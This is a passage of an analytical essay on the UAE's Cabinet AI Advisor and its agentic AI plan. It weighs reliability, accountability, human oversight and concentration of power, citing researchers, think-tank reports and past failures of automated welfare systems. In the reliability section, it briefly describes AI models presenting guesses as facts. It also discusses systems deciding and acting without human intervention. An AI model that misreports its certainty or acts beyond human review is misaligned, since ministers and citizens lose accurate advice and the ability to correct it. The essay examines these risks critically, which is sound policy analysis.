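Mohammed Al Ketbi, another of the experts, said that agentic AI can track progress after a decision and identify delays and risks, which would help to narrow the gap between what the government decides and what it achieves. Officials could use the same records to check the Advisor. If it forecast that a licensing reform would attract 500 new companies in a year, they could count the companies a year later. After a few dozen forecasts, they would know roughly how far to trust it, and on which subjects.

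The third expert, Sultan Al Raeesi, praised the Advisor as a practical model of AI in policymaking but said that its growing role must come with clear rules on transparency, verification and accountability, which are also the foreign critics' main concerns.

### Whether the advice is reliable

Researchers raised concerns about the lawmaking programme in the Financial Times article *UAE set to use AI to write laws in world first* (April 2025). Vincent Straub of Oxford University said that AI models "continue to hallucinate" (make things up) and have problems with reliability and robustness. "We can't trust them," he said. Marina De Vos, a computer scientist at Bath University, worried that the AI might propose something that makes sense to a machine but would be absurd in a human society.

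Mark Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, made a similar point a week after the Cabinet seat announcement. Bardsley quotes him in *Age of AI* as saying that the technology was "still very brittle" and needed human oversight. Daley was talking about AI at work in general, although the article opens with the UAE's announcement.

Models have improved greatly since then, and Straub's "We can't trust them" is now too sweeping, but the problems he named remain. How much harm these problems do depends partly on whether a model flags uncertain answers.

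Suppose two models each lack the answers to 20 of 100 questions. The first presents guesses as facts for 12 of them, while the second does so for only one and answers "I don't know" to the other 19. The second would be much safer for ministers to rely on, even though both lack the same number of answers. The government has not said which models the Advisor uses, so outsiders cannot tell which kind the Cabinet has. The Advisor can look things up in approved sources, which should reduce guessing, but it could still misread them.

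A model may also be inconsistent, answering a question correctly and then getting it wrong when somebody rephrases it. Even a small inconsistency could matter in a Cabinet, because two ministries might submit similar proposals in different words and receive opposite recommendations without knowing it. Officials could guard against this by submitting each proposal several times with the wording changed and telling ministers where the answers differed. This would take little effort and give ministers a rough idea of how firm the advice was.

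Ministers would probably catch the weird proposals that worried De Vos more easily than other mistakes. A plausible report that omits something important is more dangerous. An assessment of a new labour law might cover employers' costs in detail and barely mention migrant workers, because the approved sources contain little about them. Daley thinks recent models can help with bias, since officials can tell them in plain English which biases to avoid and require them to explain their criteria. This works best for biases that someone has already identified.

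Human advisers make mistakes too. *AI-Generated Law* notes that a single typo in a 900-page law nearly brought down the American health care reforms in 2015. If ministers treat the AI as one source among several, it can be useful without being perfect, and people who know the subject have a chance to catch its errors. The reliability objection is much stronger against a system that acts on its own recommendations, as the Cabinet's new system for issuing decisions might conceivably do.

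### Who answers for the advice

Officials have repeatedly promised that people will stay in charge. Maryam Al Hammadi, the Cabinet's Secretary-General, told the World Economic Forum in January 2026 that in the lawmaking programme "responsibility and authority must always remain firmly human", according to the UAE Cabinet. Eight days later Al Roumi (2026), a minister of state, wrote in *The UAE shows the difference between a government that uses AI* that algorithms used in public decisions must be explainable, responsibility must be clearly assigned, and citizens must know when and how the government uses AI.

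The Cabinet AI Advisor only partly meets Al Roumi's standard. The government announced it, so citizens know it exists. But they do not know which decisions it has influenced, and the government does not appear to have named an official responsible for it.

The promises of human control are also hard to reconcile with the agentic AI plan. Dubai Protocol's *Mohammed bin Rashid reviews progress of project to deploy Agentic AI* (2026), published in May, still gives the aim as "autonomous execution and decision-making". The two could be compatible if AI handled routine services by itself while people decided on laws and Cabinet business. That division would be sensible, but the official texts do not set it out.

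The government also issued a non-binding AI charter in 2024. Its twelve principles, summarised in the UAE government's *The UAE Charter for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, include transparency, accountability and the "irreplaceable value of human judgment". In *The new playbook for AI leadership*, a report for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, Ray, Pan and Brens (2026) found that the UAE's ethical guidelines lack enforcement mechanisms. They gave the country 2.5 out of 5 for the guidelines and their implementation. Google paid for the report and the UAE embassy funds other work at the same centre, so the researchers had no obvious reason to judge the UAE harshly.

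Without enforcement, it could easily become unclear who is responsible for bad advice. If the Cabinet approved a housing subsidy after the Advisor had badly underestimated its cost, the housing minister could blame the Advisor, while the staff who run it could reply that ministers made the decision. A minister can question a human economist about an estimate and dismiss the economist if the answers are poor, but someone else has to answer for an AI adviser's estimate.

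In Computer Weekly's *UAE’s push towards agentic AI raises stakes for governance and accountability*, Aben Pagar, a consultant at Konexo, said that every AI system should have a designated owner responsible for its performance, risks and compliance for as long as it is in use. He also wanted people to be able to challenge decisions that AI had influenced. He was discussing public services, but a named owner would suit the Cabinet equally well.

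The new federal AI authority would be a poor independent auditor because it reports directly to the Cabinet. It could set good technical standards for the Advisor, but it would be checking a system that its own superiors had approved and were using.

Ministers' formal authority to decide also means little if they almost always accept the system's recommendations. No study appears to have measured how often they do. A high rate of agreement could mean either that the advice was excellent or that ministers were not reading it critically. The Cabinet Office could learn more by asking ministers to record their views before seeing each recommendation, then checking how often they changed their minds and whether they changed them for the better. Al Hassan (2026), in *When AI lightens the workload, decisions get heavier*, argues that institutions must preserve human judgment and accountability to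 maintain trust, and these records would show whether the Cabinet was doing so.

Two essays on other systems are often harsher than anything written about the Cabinet seat, but only some of their criticism applies to it. In *This Is No Way to Rule a Country*, Schmidt and Sorota discuss Albania, whose prime minister announced that an AI avatar called Diella would choose the winners of government contracts. They object that this leaves nobody to hold accountable. The objection applies less to an adviser, because the UAE's ministers can still be held accountable.

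Their other point, that algorithms cannot choose between competing values, is harder to answer. Before the Advisor can make a recommendation on driverless taxis, somebody must decide how much safer roads count against drivers' jobs. If that choice is hidden in the system's instructions, ministers may mistake a political judgment for a technical one. The Advisor could avoid this by describing the options and their effects without ranking them, although busy ministers would probably find that less useful.

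The second essay concerns the agentic AI plan. Gabriela Ramos, a former senior UNESCO official, and Emilija Stojmenova Duh, a former Slovenian minister of digital transformation, wrote *Beware of Government by AI* for Project Syndicate, and the Taipei Times (2026) reprinted it. They called the plan "reckless" and described what had happened when other governments relied on automated systems:

- In the Netherlands, a system wrongly accused about 35,000 families of childcare benefit fraud.
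- In Australia, the Robodebt scheme pursued 433,000 welfare recipients for A$1.7 billion in supposed debts.
- In Arkansas and Idaho, algorithms cut home care for some disabled people by 20 to 50 percent.

Ramos and Stojmenova Duh wrote that under the UAE's scheme AI would analyse, decide and act without human intervention. The announcement, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *From the UAE* (2026), does say that AI "analyses, decides, executes, and improves in real time". But Sheikh Mohammed used "without human intervention" to describe what AI models can already do, and he did not rule out human review of the government's own systems. The OECD's incident monitor, in *UAE Plans Massive Government Automation with Agentic AI* (2026), classed the plan as a "hazard", meaning it could plausibly lead to harm but had not yet done so.

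The systems in the essay made decisions about individual people, who then had to prove that the computer was wrong. A Cabinet adviser does not stop anyone's benefits, and its mistakes would reach ministers first, who could reject them. If they did not, a mistake could become a national rule that applied to everyone. The essay's objection that people could not reconstruct how a system had reached its result applies to advice as much as to decisions.

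### Fast experiments and few outside checks

Keegan McBride of the Oxford Internet Institute told the Financial Times that the autocratic UAE had found it easier than many democracies to digitalise its government. "They can sort of experiment with things," he said of the lawmaking programme. By then, MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company, had already added an AI observer to its board.

*The Future of AI in the GCC Post-NPM Landscape* (Albous, Alboloushi and Lacheret, 2025) provides evidence for McBride's view. It compares the UAE with Kuwait, which is also rich and well connected, using 62 public documents and 39 interviews with officials. In Kuwait, the Cabinet, parliament and two agencies could each hold up a project. One engineer complained that parliament wanted fortnightly updates "before we even test a chatbot". In the UAE, an adviser said ministries "ask 'by when', not 'why'" when the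 AI Office tells them to connect their systems.

Dubai's government reports that its digital programme saved 7.7 million hours of work and 725 million dirhams, or nearly $200 million. These self-reported savings are in public services and are much easier to measure than the value of better advice to a Cabinet. Still, an AI adviser needs data from every ministry, and a government can probably supply it sooner if its ministries follow orders.

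The National's editorial *The UAE is on a journey to see what Agentic AI can* (2026) describes the agentic AI plan's two-year timetable as a chance "to see what works and what doesn't". That is a reasonable argument for moving quickly if someone records the failures and can talk about them. Ministers judged on how fast they adopt AI have little reason to report that it gave them bad advice, and restrictions on the UAE's press make it hard for journalists to find out for themselves.

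The remark about "by when" therefore counts against the UAE as well as for it, because "why" is sometimes the right question. Albous and colleagues concluded that the country's main risk is "legitimacy and contestability, not delivery speed". Their interviews ended in May 2025, a month before the UAE announced the Cabinet seat, and they acknowledge that officials in such a setting may have been guarded. If so, the interviews probably understate the problem. A year later, Ray and colleagues similarly wrote that the UAE's agility brings real advantages but leaves fewer opportunities for public deliberation and independent oversight.

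*AI-Generated Law* goes further, treating concentrated power as the main danger of AI in lawmaking. It argues that AI would give the UAE's hereditary rulers new tools to enact and enforce the policies they prefer. Because AI can write rules for thousands of special cases, it could also help officials hide favours in a law where no human reader would notice them. Toukan (2025) raises the broader worry about AI in the Gulf as a whole in her title, *The Gulf’s AI Rise and the Risk of Entrenching Authoritarianism*.

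It is unclear how much a Cabinet adviser would add to this danger, since the rulers already appoint the ministers and approve the laws and don't need software to get their way. The adviser might have more effect on the balance of power within the government. Today a minister who wants support for a weak proposal has to persuade economists and lawyers, some of whom may object. If the Cabinet came to rely on the Advisor instead, whoever chose its sources and wrote its instructions could influence every proposal, and few people would be able to notice.

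The system could also make objections harder to suppress. A junior official may hesitate to tell a powerful minister that a project will lose money, but an AI adviser has no career to protect. This benefit depends on the people who configure the system, whose own careers could be at risk, and on ministers seeing its assessment before anyone softens it.

Albous and colleagues propose several checks that would not slow the government down much. One is an independent audit office for algorithms, with its own budget, which would report each year to the Federal National Council. Another is a public register of high-risk automated decision systems, which would list each system's purpose and data and allow 30 days for comment. The government could add the Advisor to this register without revealing Cabinet papers, although the register was not designed for Cabinet advice.

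Auditing the advice itself would be harder. Cabinets in democracies also keep their papers secret, often for decades, and ministers would be less frank if they expected outsiders to read everything. The government could instead give auditors the Advisor's recommendations after a year or two, once the decisions were public. The auditors could then compare its forecasts with what had happened.
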